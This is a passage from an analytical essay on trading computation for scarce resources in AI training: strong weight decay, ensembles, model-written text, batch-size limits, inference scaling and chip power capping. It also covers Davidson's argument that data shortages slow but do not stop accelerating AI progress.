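One of those safeguards is weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each training step and so makes it harder for a model to memorise particular passages. Developers usually set its strength at 0.1. Kim and colleagues asked what the best setting would be for a developer with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute. At the usual strength, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. At up to 32 times that strength, the loss kept falling as the model grew, and followed

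loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions. The team also trained several models on the same text, varying only their random starting values and the order of the text, and averaged their predictions. Such a group of models is an ensemble. One theory of why it helps is that each model picks up only some of the useful patterns in the text, and different models pick up different ones.

| Training method, with 200 million tokens | Estimated lowest loss | Text the standard method would need |
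|---|---|---|
| Standard weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | the same |
| Strong weight decay, one model of unlimited size | 3.43 | 2.29 times as much |
| Unlimited number of models with 300 million parameters each | 3.27 | – |
| Unlimited number of models of unlimited size | 3.17 | 5.17 times as much |

Every row except the first is an extrapolation. The best ensemble the team trained had five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. By the 6ND rule, training it took roughly 11,000 times the compute of one compute-optimal pass over the 200 million tokens, although the standard method also takes many times the compute of such a pass. The formula puts the loss of a single 1.4-billion-parameter model within 0.04 of its limit, so even an unlimited increase in size would gain very little.

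Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens. For the three methods with an entry in the last column, loss fell with more text at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24 and loss floors of 1.89 to 1.96. If those fits hold, the best method would always match the standard method trained on about five times as much text. At the pace of growth described above, this would delay the ceiling by two and a half years, on top of the delay from repetition, which the standard method already uses.

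Strong weight decay can make models worse when text is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising it tenfold cut their overfitting constant P by about 70 per cent but increased the loss of models that saw each token once. The stronger decay helped only as compute grew relative to text. With 250 million unique tokens and the most compute they tested on that amount, it lowered the loss by about 0.13.

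Whether these methods also change σ is harder to tell. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned weight decay and the number of passes separately for each of 20 combinations of model size and unique text. They summarised the results as

loss = 0.31 + (39.3/N^0.796 + 92.4/U^0.697)^0.179

with N and U in billions. As with the *Skaling* formula in the previous section, the outer exponent does not affect the isoquants. The inner exponents put σ between 0.56 and 0.59. The same form fitted to Kim and colleagues' runs puts it between 0.41 and 0.52. Both ranges lie well below the 0.74 of the corrected Chinchilla law, which suggests that once a developer has squeezed the text this hard, a larger model is a poorer replacement for more of it.

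Part of the difference comes from the formula. The Chinchilla form, fitted to the same 20 runs, gives a σ between 0.66 and 0.77. The new formula deserves more weight within the tested range, because Xu and colleagues held out the runs with the most text and it predicted them with about a fifth of the Chinchilla form's error. But its floor of 0.31 is far below the 1.9 or so that Kim and colleagues estimated, so any projection to much larger datasets is doubtful. Model size and unique text remain complements in all of these fits.

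### Presenting the same text in different forms

A repeated passage might teach a model more if it looked different each time. Diffusion language models are trained this way. Each pass hides a different random share of the passage's tokens, and the model has to restore them from the visible ones on both sides. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared these models with ordinary left-to-right ones on repeated data. The diffusion models did better beyond a certain amount of compute.

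Later tests attributed most of that advantage to weak safeguards against overfitting in the ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) found that the benefit came mainly from hiding tokens, and that ordinary models with enough weight decay and random disruption during training could match or beat diffusion. Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model on 100 million tokens. At 257 million parameters, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88 with standard weight decay, compared with 3.48 and 3.42 with strong weight decay. The calculation can overstate a diffusion model's loss, so the last two results are roughly equal. The diffusion model with standard weight decay needed 483 passes through the data to reach 3.60, while the ordinary model with strong weight decay reached 3.42 in 16.

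Hiding tokens still helps a little. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary models on both intact and partly hidden text. Compared with strong weight decay alone, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text with 200 to 400 million tokens, but only 1.06 times with 100 million. A factor of 1.3 delays the ceiling by about five months. Chai and Xiong split the same words into different tokens on each pass, which raised the loss in runs of four passes or fewer and lowered it in runs of eight or more. At 16 passes, it offset much, but not all, of the damage from repetition. These methods raise the ceiling slightly, but their gains probably overlap because they all work by discouraging memorisation.

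### Text written by models

A developer can also have a model write new training text. Kim and colleagues sampled text from an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on the mixture. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32 and the new model 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. The new model kept most of the ensemble's advantage and needed an eighth of the compute to run.

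More surprisingly, the method worked even when the text came from a single model the same size as the student. The student outperformed its teacher and reached a loss of about 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size trained directly. The teacher had seen only the same 200 million tokens, so its text could not add facts missing from them, but the extra computation got more out of the same data. One explanation is that the student combines the patterns its teacher learned with others it finds itself, much as an ensemble does.

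On this evidence, text of this kind mainly reduces the compute needed to reach the ensemble limits in the table, since neither student did better than those limits. Other researchers had found that models trained on model-written text can deteriorate, and Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the original text in the mixture. In 2026 Xu and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, had a model rephrase whole documents and reported that the loss on web text improved as the amount of rephrased text grew. Text from a model trained on a much larger dataset also passes on what that model learned from other human writing, so any gain partly reflects additional human data.

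### Tasks with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks does not need examples of good answers. The model attempts a task many times, and a program checks each attempt, for instance by running tests on the model's code. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. Computation therefore produces the training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way by playing against itself. No fixed stock of human games limited how good it could become, so in such a domain computation and human examples behave as substitutes, with σ above one. This judgement rests on how the method works and on cases like AlphaZero, because the elasticities fitted above describe text prediction.

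People still have to supply the tasks and the means of checking them. According to Tom Davidson's 2026 essay for the research organisation Forethought, OpenAI has reportedly hired more than 100 former investment bankers, at about $150 an hour, to build financial models as training examples. Mercor, a marketplace for such expert work, reportedly had annualised revenue of about $2 billion by mid-2026, although Davidson cautions that such figures considerably overstate how much top-level expertise goes into the leading models. Experts can also write tasks they cannot solve but know how to check, and a model that succeeds at one produces a better example than any human could have given.

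In reinforcement learning, a model may take hundreds or thousands of steps before it learns whether it has succeeded, so each attempt yields little information for the computation it uses. Davidson's assessment is that skill gained on one kind of task still seems to transfer only weakly to others. Reinforcement learning can overcome a shortage of data for tasks that a developer can generate and check in large numbers, but not for other tasks.

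### Davidson's case that data shortages slow progress without stopping it

Davidson asks whether a lack of data could prevent a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Davidson distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more data of a kind developers already have, such as more encyclopedia articles. Quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, such as an expert's step-by-step solution to a hard problem. Coverage means data on skills and knowledge missing from the dataset, such as how to operate the machines in a particular factory.

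Davidson expects quantity to matter least. Progress in software consists of reaching the same capability with less compute and less data, so it does not depend on a growing dataset. Researchers do run more and more experiments, but they can use the same data in each one. (Some improvements may work only in larger training runs. Davidson treats that as a limit on compute.)

Data quality is a more serious problem. Developers have so far improved their data largely by filtering out poor text and paying experts to record what they know. Once AI systems surpass the best experts, there is no better human work to collect, so the systems must create better examples themselves by thinking for longer or devising harder tasks. Davidson argues that this slows every later step by about the same proportion. Suppose the step from human level to somewhat above it would have taken four months, and the next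 step one month. If both take 50 per cent longer, they last six months and one and a half months, so progress still accelerates.

New research techniques create the problem of coverage. Davidson expects AI systems to match human researchers first through their numbers, speed and breadth of knowledge, while still learning much less efficiently. Current language models train on 100,000 to a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. They learned about the Transformer, the design behind most of them, from the original paper and millions of human-written explanations, discussions and programs. When an AI system has just invented a technique, no such literature exists. AI systems might therefore match human researchers on existing techniques but fall behind them on new ones, a disadvantage that Davidson calls the "paradigm tax".

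Developers could address this problem by having AI systems write many varied examples for each new technique, or by finding ways to learn from fewer examples. Writing examples takes computation each time, and Davidson notes that data written entirely by models often works less well than a mixture that includes human writing. Learning from fewer examples would remove the problem permanently. In either case, Davidson expects the problem to delay the acceleration but not stop it, and would be surprised if shortfalls in data quality and coverage together made it take more than twice as long.

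The argument depends on the handicap lengthening each step by roughly the same proportion. The handicap could grow, because each new technique may have less in common with anything people have written about. In Davidson's example, it would have to grow a great deal to cancel the acceleration. If the first step takes 50 per cent longer, the second would have to take six times as long as it would without the handicap to last as long as the first. If the acceleration were weaker, a smaller increase would cancel it. The essay makes a plausible case for a constant handicap but has no measurements of it.

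Davidson is less confident about the period before such an acceleration, and thinks a data shortage could cause a significant delay then. Programming data is abundant, but few records show good judgement about which research to pursue, and developers may have to create data for most parts of a researcher's job.

After an acceleration, AI would still have to learn the rest of the economy's jobs. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their work for four months, they would provide more than 300 years of experience. Firms might refuse to share these records because their private knowledge distinguishes them from competitors. Davidson expects many to agree if the resulting system works only for them, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year.

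### Skills that no dataset contains

Most of the methods in this section get more value from text that a developer already has, so they can't supply a skill that appears nowhere in that text. In a CES function with σ at or below one, output is zero when either input is zero, so no amount of computation would produce a skill without some examples of it. On this view, the shortage that matters is in the range of skills the text covers, and gains measured on ordinary web text are a misleading guide to how far computation can replace data.

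Some of the 2026 results fit this view. Xu and colleagues examined the cases where hiding tokens had helped their largest model most. The correct next token was often a common word or a punctuation mark, and the difficulty lay in the unusual or garbled text before it. The model had become better at using the passage it was given, but there was little sign that it had gained knowledge. Its score on a test of science questions rose from 57.8 to 60.0 per cent. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give 50 per cent, its score rose from 45 to 55 per cent, so the ten-point gain is less impressive than its size suggests. These models were trained on only 100 million tokens, so they are weak evidence about the largest systems. AI companies' spending on expert demonstrations also supports this view, since a company that could produce those skills with its own chips would have little reason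 to buy them.

Other results suggest that a model can learn much from a small amount of data on a subject. Kim and colleagues further trained an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests, slightly more than the 39.2 per cent of a model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the team tuned the training settings only for the smaller dataset. Even so, computation made up for the loss of about 95 per cent of a specialised dataset. One kind of data can also substitute for another. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, adding Python code to scarce English text could help as much as doubling the text, even on tests that involved no programming.

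Davidson accepts that a trained model transfers poorly to unfamiliar tasks, such as from chess to Go, but argues that learning methods transfer well. The same AlphaZero procedure mastered both games, and the Transformer, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. If AI research produced a method that learned as efficiently as a person, developers could teach a model a missing skill with only as many examples as a person needs, and they could collect those quickly.

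This reply assumes that AI systems can do the research before they have such a method. A reader commenting on the essay doubts this, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field and so must be learned from few examples. A sustained acceleration may therefore be impossible until AI systems already learn about as efficiently as people. Davidson expects the systems' speed and numbers to compensate in the meantime. Reinforcement learning could settle the disagreement if it taught this judgement, but checking a decision about what to research often requires doing the research, which takes time and computation.

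## Trading computation for time

A developer with enough text still has to wait for the training run to finish, and adding chips shortens the wait only up to a point. The developer can also avoid a larger run by letting an existing model compute for longer on each question. This saves training time but makes every answer slower and more expensive. Both methods have diminishing returns.

### Why training steps must follow one another

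Training adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. An optimiser, a rule for turning gradients into adjustments, then moves every parameter in a direction that should lower the loss. The next step cannot start until the parameters have been adjusted, because its gradient depends on them. Research teams also have to run experiments in sequence when the result of one determines what the next should be.

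A training run on 1.4 trillion tokens with 4 million tokens in each batch takes 350,000 steps. If each step takes ten seconds, the run lasts about 40 days. A developer with more chips can shorten the run by using larger batches, which reduces the number of steps, or by dividing each step among more chips so that it finishes sooner. The amount of random noise in the gradient limits how much larger batches help, and the time chips spend exchanging data limits how many can usefully share a step.

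The noise arises because a batch is only a sample of the text, so its gradient is an estimate. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived how much progress a step makes with a batch of size B:

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + B_noise/B)

The gradient noise scale, B_noise, measures how much the gradient varies between examples relative to its average size. When the batch is much smaller than B_noise, doubling it nearly doubles the progress of each step, so the run needs about half as many steps and hardly any extra computation. When the batch is ten times B_noise, each step makes 91 per cent of the maximum progress, and doubling the batch raises this only to 95 per cent.

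### The elasticity between steps and computation

By averaging over many steps, McCandlish and colleagues obtained a relation for whole training runs:

(S/Smin − 1)(E/Emin − 1) = 1

S is the number of steps a run takes to reach a given level of performance, and E is the number of examples it processes. (E no longer stands for the loss floor.) Smin is the number of steps needed with an unlimited batch size, and Emin is the number of examples needed with very small batches. Multiplying out the brackets and rearranging gives

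Smin/S + Emin/E = 1

For a given model, each example takes a fixed amount of computation, so E measures computation. S measures time if every step takes equally long. Along the curve, a term in E⁻¹ and a term in S⁻¹ add up to a constant, so the curve is an isoquant of a CES function with ρ = −1, which gives σ = 0.5.

The ratio Emin/Smin is called the critical batch size. The table shows what the relation implies for batches above and below it.

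| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Steps, relative to the minimum | Computation, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 101 |

Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum computation. At ten times the critical size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum steps and 11 times the minimum computation. If the number of chips grows in proportion to the batch, the first tenfold increase in the table, from a tenth of the critical size to the critical size, makes the run 5.5 times as fast and uses 1.8 times the computation. The next tenfold increase cuts the time by only 45 per cent and uses 5.5 times the computation.

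A developer may care more about the number of chips than about total operations. On the same assumptions, the elasticity of substitution (σ) between chips and time is close to one for small batches, where doubling the chips halves the time. It is 0.75 at the critical batch size and falls towards 0.5 for very large batches.

The derivation rests on simplifications that McCandlish and colleagues called unfounded, so its value depends on how well it describes real runs. They tested it on eight tasks, including image recognition, language and games, and found that the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, provide some independent support for the shape of the curve. They fitted the number of steps as a constant plus a second constant divided by a power of the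 batch size. Setting that power to one, which gives the 2018 curve, predicted about as well as letting it vary. Their largest model had 1.2 billion parameters.

### How the useful batch size grows

If larger runs could use proportionally larger batches, the minimum number of steps would stay the same and a developer with enough chips could always finish on time. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training language models of five sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20 per cent more computation than with perfect scaling. This stricter definition gives a size a little over a fifth of that given by the 2018 definition. With the amount of text fixed, a model ten times as large could use a batch only 22 per cent larger. When the model and the text both grew tenfold, the critical batch size roughly tripled. It therefore depends much more on the amount of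 text than on the size of the model.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) restates the result as a critical batch size of 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. With ten times as many training tokens, a developer can use batches about three times as large, but still needs about 3.4 times as many steps.

Other estimates of the rate differ. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, found that the batch size giving the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, D, grows as D^0.57, and lists earlier exponents from 0.38 to 0.69. Over that range, a tenfold increase in text multiplies the number of steps by between two and four. This batch size is different from the critical batch size, but every listed exponent is below one, so a run on more text needs more steps. Unless each step becomes faster, the run takes longer, however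 many chips the developer has.

The useful batch size also changes during a run. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) took saved copies of two partly trained models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and continued training each copy for 2 billion tokens with several batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch that did not noticeably raise the loss. This batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. The noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude and, for the larger model, followed a different pattern. That undermines the 2018 method of predicting the critical batch size, at least for language models, though not necessarily the shape of the trade-off.

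A developer can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them later. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way in 43 per cent fewer steps and reached a slightly lower loss. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026), a run that built up to batches of 7.8 million tokens reached nearly the same loss as a run that used that size throughout, with about a quarter of the text. Companies already enlarge batches during training, though according to *LIBRA* (2026) they still tune the schedule by hand for each model. Meta increased Llama 3's batches from 4 million to 16 million tokens, and those of MiniMax-01, a Chinese model, grew from 16 million to 128 million.

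### Objections to the 2018 relation

The 2018 relation implies that the smallest possible batch always needs the least text. Schaipp points out that this conflicts with experience of AdamW, a widely used optimiser, for which the best batch contains many examples and grows with the amount of text. Schaipp's alternative adds separate penalties for small batches and for few steps:

loss = L₀ + A/N^α + B/M^β + C/S^γ

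L₀ is the loss floor, N the number of parameters, M the batch size in tokens and S the number of steps. Even with an unlimited batch, the last penalty remains, so a given loss requires a minimum number of steps. The fitted exponents imply that β is about 0.14 and γ about 0.18, so σ between batch size and steps is about 0.86.

That is within the range of 0.5 to 1 that the 2018 relation gives for chips and time, but the minimum number of steps could be far lower. Taken literally, Schaipp's constants imply that a run with an unlimited batch could match the loss of a run at the best batch size in about a hundredth of the steps, whereas under the 2018 relation a run at the critical batch size can at most halve its steps. The estimate of a hundredth deserves little confidence, because Schaipp warns that the law predicts losses poorly away from the best batch size, and an unlimited batch is as far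 from it as possible.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, found a related problem when the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, stays constant for most of a run and is lowered only at the end, as many developers now do. During the constant phase, small batches needed less text to reach moderate losses, as the 2018 relation predicts, but large batches needed less text to reach low losses. Zhou and colleagues replaced the relation with a three-part curve that keeps the minimum number of steps and adds a minimum batch size, below which a run never reaches the target loss. Between the minimum number of steps and the number that uses the least text, extra computation still shortens training. Beyond that second number, smaller batches require both more steps and more text.

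The floor on steps therefore remains after both revisions, but a better optimiser can lower it. *Muon* (2025) reports that the Muon optimiser needs 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows as batch size increases. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) finds that Muon's critical batch size is at least comparable to AdamW's.

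### Repeated text makes time scarcer

A developer who repeats scarce text has less to gain from extra chips, because smaller batches can give better results and can be split across fewer chips. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models for many passes over a billion tokens and tuned the batch size along with the other settings. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, cutting the batch from about 2.1 million tokens to 260,000 lowered the best loss from 3.12 to 2.98. The noise in small batches probably makes it harder for the model to memorise the text.

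Large batches helped only when time was short. With a deadline equivalent to 8,000 steps, a large batch on 64 chips gave the lowest loss. With 32,000 steps, using more chips to enlarge the batch gave a higher loss than a small batch on 16 chips.

Min extrapolated these results to a model with 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion unique tokens. Coming within 0.001 of the lowest possible loss would take 214 passes and 340 million steps. The run would need 6,144 of Nvidia's H100 chips, fewer than large companies have used for a single run, but would last 22.6 years. Dividing each step among more chips could shorten the run. In a simulation, using eight times as many chips made each step of a 70-billion-parameter model 3.75 times as fast, and dividing the steps further gave no more speed. If that speed-up applied to the whole run, it would still take about six years.

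The extrapolation goes far beyond the models Min trained, and Min presents it only as an illustration. A developer who accepted a slightly higher loss could also stop earlier. Even so, it shows that some methods of using computation to make up for missing text also take a great deal of time, which a count of operations does not measure.

### Moving data between chips

Chips can share a training step by each taking part of the batch, part of the calculations in each layer, or some of the layers. They then have to exchange results over a network. As more chips share the same step, each one does less arithmetic for every number it sends or receives, and eventually it spends much of its time waiting.

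Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled how large a run could become before this waiting mattered. They estimated that in a three-month run on H100 chips, each chip would fall below 80 per cent of the speed it could sustain alone once the run exceeded about 2 × 10^28 operations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Beyond that size, extra chips still speed up a run, but ten times as many typically do only about five times as much work.

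For a three-month training run, extra chips stop helping at about 2 × 10^31 operations. The calculation assumes a model with 100 blocks of layers. Each block needs two matrix multiplications when the model makes its prediction and two when training corrects it, and all 400 must happen in sequence. If each takes at least nine microseconds, a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds, so at most about 2.2 billion steps fit in three months. At 4 million tokens per step, that is 8.8 × 10^15 tokens, the compute-optimal amount for about 440 trillion parameters. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six (the 6ND rule) gives the limit of about 2 × 10^31 operations.

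The largest possible run is proportional to the square of

(batch size / number of layers) × (training time / delay per multiplication)

Halving the deadline therefore cuts the largest possible run to a quarter. By the same formula, a run of 10^28 operations could in principle finish in about two days, though it would use chips inefficiently. At 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10^30 operations would have cost over a trillion dollars, so a developer would exhaust any plausible budget before delays limited the size of the run. For runs that developers can afford, the cost of chips is a more likely reason than delays for waiting months.

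The estimates depend heavily on how fast the batch size grows with training compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that it grows with the sixth root. If it grows at close to the cube root, as DeepSeek had reported, efficiency begins to fall at 3 × 10^33 operations instead of 2 × 10^28. The two authors considered this rather optimistic. The later measurements fall between the two assumptions, which correspond to exponents of 0.17 and 0.33. If the amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, Zhang and colleagues' result implies an exponent of 0.24, and Schaipp's implies 0.28.

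Actual batches are also now larger than the 4 million tokens assumed in the calculation. With the same number of layers, Llama 3's batch of 16 million tokens would raise both limits sixteenfold, and MiniMax-01's 128 million would raise them about a thousandfold. The 2024 limits therefore now look too low, although a company may accept some waste to finish sooner, so its choice of batch size does not prove that the whole batch is useful. Better hardware would raise the limits further, leaving aside the electricity that faster chips use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that cutting all delays tenfold and connecting every chip with Nvidia's fastest links would allow efficient runs of up to 5 × 10^31 operations.

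### Longer thinking in place of a larger training run

After training, a developer can improve a model's answers by giving it more inference compute. The model can write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or write many answers from which a person or program selects one. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the trade-off between training and inference compute in 2023, before models that reason at length became common. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* summarises their estimate as saving about 90 per cent of training compute by using 10 to 100 times as much inference compute. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes their caution that this was a rule of thumb and varied significantly between techniques and subjects. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*,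 which draws on the same work and a 2021 study by Jones, estimates that using ten times the inference compute is equivalent to using three to ten times the compute for training on text.

Using less compute for training and more for inference reduces total compute only if people don't use the model too much, because a developer trains the model once but runs inference for every answer. If cutting training compute by 90 per cent means using ten times as much compute for inference, the total falls only if inference would otherwise have used less than a tenth of the original training compute. If inference needs a hundred times as much, the threshold is about 1 per cent.

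Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many* describes training and inference compute as substitutable only within a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, with diminishing returns outside it. If every further tenfold cut in training compute required the same multiple of inference compute, the two inputs would follow a Cobb–Douglas function, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of one. On the paper's account, σ is near one in the middle of the range and below one towards the ends.

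MIRI's comparison of models that reason at length is roughly in line with the 2023 estimate. Models trained with a tenth of the compute needed about 14 times as many inference tokens (1.6 million rather than 111,300) to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. If the smaller training budget also produced a model a third of the size, as the Chinchilla law would suggest, each token took a third of the computation, and the increase in total inference computation was closer to fivefold. Other differences in how the models were trained may have affected the comparison.

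*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) combines training and inference compute in one scaling law. It finds that a developer who plans to draw several answers per question should train a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because a smaller model can generate more answers with the same compute.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that relying on inference creates a lasting economic burden, because each use incurs the cost again. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the burden may not last, because the price of reaching a given capability falls rapidly. It agrees with Ord that extra inference is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can solve by thinking longer.

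### Problems the model almost never solves

A reliable way to recognise correct answers matters most for hard problems. Suppose a model makes independent attempts at a problem and a program can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one correct answer. For the same 90 per cent chance, the model needs about 2,300 attempts if each succeeds one time in a thousand, and about 2.3 million if each succeeds one time in a million. Without a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, these attempts may be useless, because the model produces far more wrong answers than right ones.

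*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a mathematical model where one system generates several answers and another scores them. When the scores are good and the task is easy enough, extra inference compute helps more than extra training compute, but this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. The result applies to a simplified learner, and neither it nor the arithmetic above measures what happens when a current model thinks for a long time about a problem it almost never solves.

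Long reasoning could do much better than repeated full attempts, because a model can build on partial results. Suppose a problem has ten stages and the model gets each one right half the time. A full attempt then succeeds about one time in a thousand. If the model can check each stage before going on, it needs about 20 single-stage attempts on average to solve the problem. If it cannot check the stages, or cannot complete one of them, thinking for longer helps much less or not at all. How far inference can replace training therefore depends on whether the task divides into stages that the model can complete and check.

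A developer needs a better training method to lower the minimum number of training steps, because adding chips does not lower it. Making more attempts also leaves each attempt's chance of success unchanged, and raising that chance usually takes more training. If further training raised it from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would need a thousandth as many attempts.

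## Chips and electricity

A developer with plenty of chips and time still needs electricity to run them. An identity connects computation to the power supply:

operations = power × operations per joule × seconds

A chip's energy efficiency can be measured as the number of operations it performs per joule. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Epoch AI, 2024) lists up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule for Nvidia's H100. Training Chinchilla took about 5.9 × 10^23 operations, so H100s working at that efficiency would use about 117 megawatt-hours. A real run would use more, because chips spend some time waiting for data and because fans and other equipment also use electricity.

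Power and time multiply each other in the identity, so a developer with half the power can do the same computation by running for twice as long. The elasticity of substitution, σ, between them is one, and only the deadline limits the substitution. Chips and power can't replace each other when chips run at a fixed speed, because each chip then needs a fixed amount of power. This is the Leontief case, where σ is zero. A data centre with power for 10,000 such chips gains nothing from another thousand, and extra power is useless without chips to use it. To get more computation from the same power, a developer has to increase the number of operations per joule by running more chips more slowly, buying more efficient chips, using less precise arithmetic or improving the software.

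### More chips at lower speeds

A chip's circuits switch on and off in time with a clock. The switching power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a faster clock needs a higher voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to speed, switching power grows with the cube of the speed. The chip also draws some power no matter how slowly it runs.

Suppose that a chip draws 0.3 + 0.7f³ units of power, where f is its speed as a share of the maximum. At full speed it draws 1 unit. To do the work of one chip at full speed, N chips must each run at f = 1/N, and their total power is

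power = 0.3N + 0.7/N²

| Chips (N) | Speed of each | Total power | σ between chips and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 1.25 | 80% | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 1.5 | 67% | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 1.67 | 60% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.78 | – |
| 3 | 33% | 0.98 | – |

Using a quarter more chips and running them at slower clocks saves 18 per cent of the power. The saving peaks at about 25 per cent, with two thirds more chips. Beyond that, the baseline power drawn by each added chip outweighs the saving from slower clocks.

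The baseline draw causes this limit. Without it, total power would be proportional to 1/N², a Cobb–Douglas function with σ equal to one, and enough chips could replace almost any amount of power. Because of the baseline draw, a developer with a fixed power supply can raise total computation by at most 33 per cent, which requires 2.2 times as many chips.

Chips are also an expensive replacement for electricity. In this example, slowing them reduces total cost only if a chip costs less than 1.1 times as much as the electricity it would use over its life at full speed. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars and, at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A developer would therefore slow such chips only if it could not get more power. Slower chips also take longer to finish each training step, and the limits on batch size and on splitting a step across chips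 restrict how much of that time extra chips can recover.

### Measured savings

Operators can cap a chip's power, and the chip then slows its clock to stay under the cap. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), from a computing centre in Erlangen, tested such caps on several chips. Capped at 400 watts instead of the maximum 700, H100s training a language model with 8 billion parameters kept 82 per cent of their speed. Making up the lost speed would take 22 per cent more chips, and total power would fall by up to 30 per cent, compared with 16 per cent in the stylised example. The saving would be smaller if the chips drew less than 700 watts at the higher setting. At 200 watts the H100 kept only 32 per cent of its speed and saved at most 11 per cent of the energy per token. As in the example, the savings peak and then shrink as the cap is lowered.

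Other measurements vary widely. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) reviews tests on trained models. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) compares power limits with direct control of the clock. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a server with two of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

| Source | Task | Change | Speed lost | Energy per token |
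|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Application Benchmarking* | Training, H100 | Limit cut from 700 to 400 W | 18% | up to 30% lower |
| *AI Application Benchmarking* | Training, H200 | Limit cut from 700 to 400 W | 35% | up to 13% lower |
| *AI Application Benchmarking* | Generating text, H100 | Limit cut from 700 to 300 W | 33% | up to 36% lower |
| *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* | Running a 65-billion-parameter model | Power limit | 5–8% | 22–24% lower |
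| *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* | Generating text | Slower clock | under 1% | up to 32% lower |
| Luo and colleagues | Reasoning, one request at a time | Limit cut from 400 to 300 W | 68% | 2.5 times as high |

Much of the variation depends on whether arithmetic or memory limits the chip's speed. When a model generates text for a few users, the chip spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory, so slower arithmetic has little effect. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues tested both cases on H100s and H200s in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026). On a task limited by memory, the H100 drew about 350 watts when allowed to, but ran just as fast when limited to 200. On heavy matrix multiplication, each additional 100 watts between 500 and 700 raised speed by about 10 per cent. The H200 has the same peak arithmetic rate as the H100, but its faster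 memory uses more power and leaves less for arithmetic under a tight limit. This helps to explain why the H200 gained less from the lower setting.

A power limit has no effect on a chip that already draws less than the limit. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* finds that this is usually the case when a model generates text, and that operators have to lower the clock directly to save energy. A limit that is too low can sharply reduce speed. The Blackwell chips ran at full speed on reasoning at 400 watts, but at less than a third of that speed at 300 watts. However, when the same server handled four requests a second, 300 watts was the most efficient setting, by about 4 per cent.

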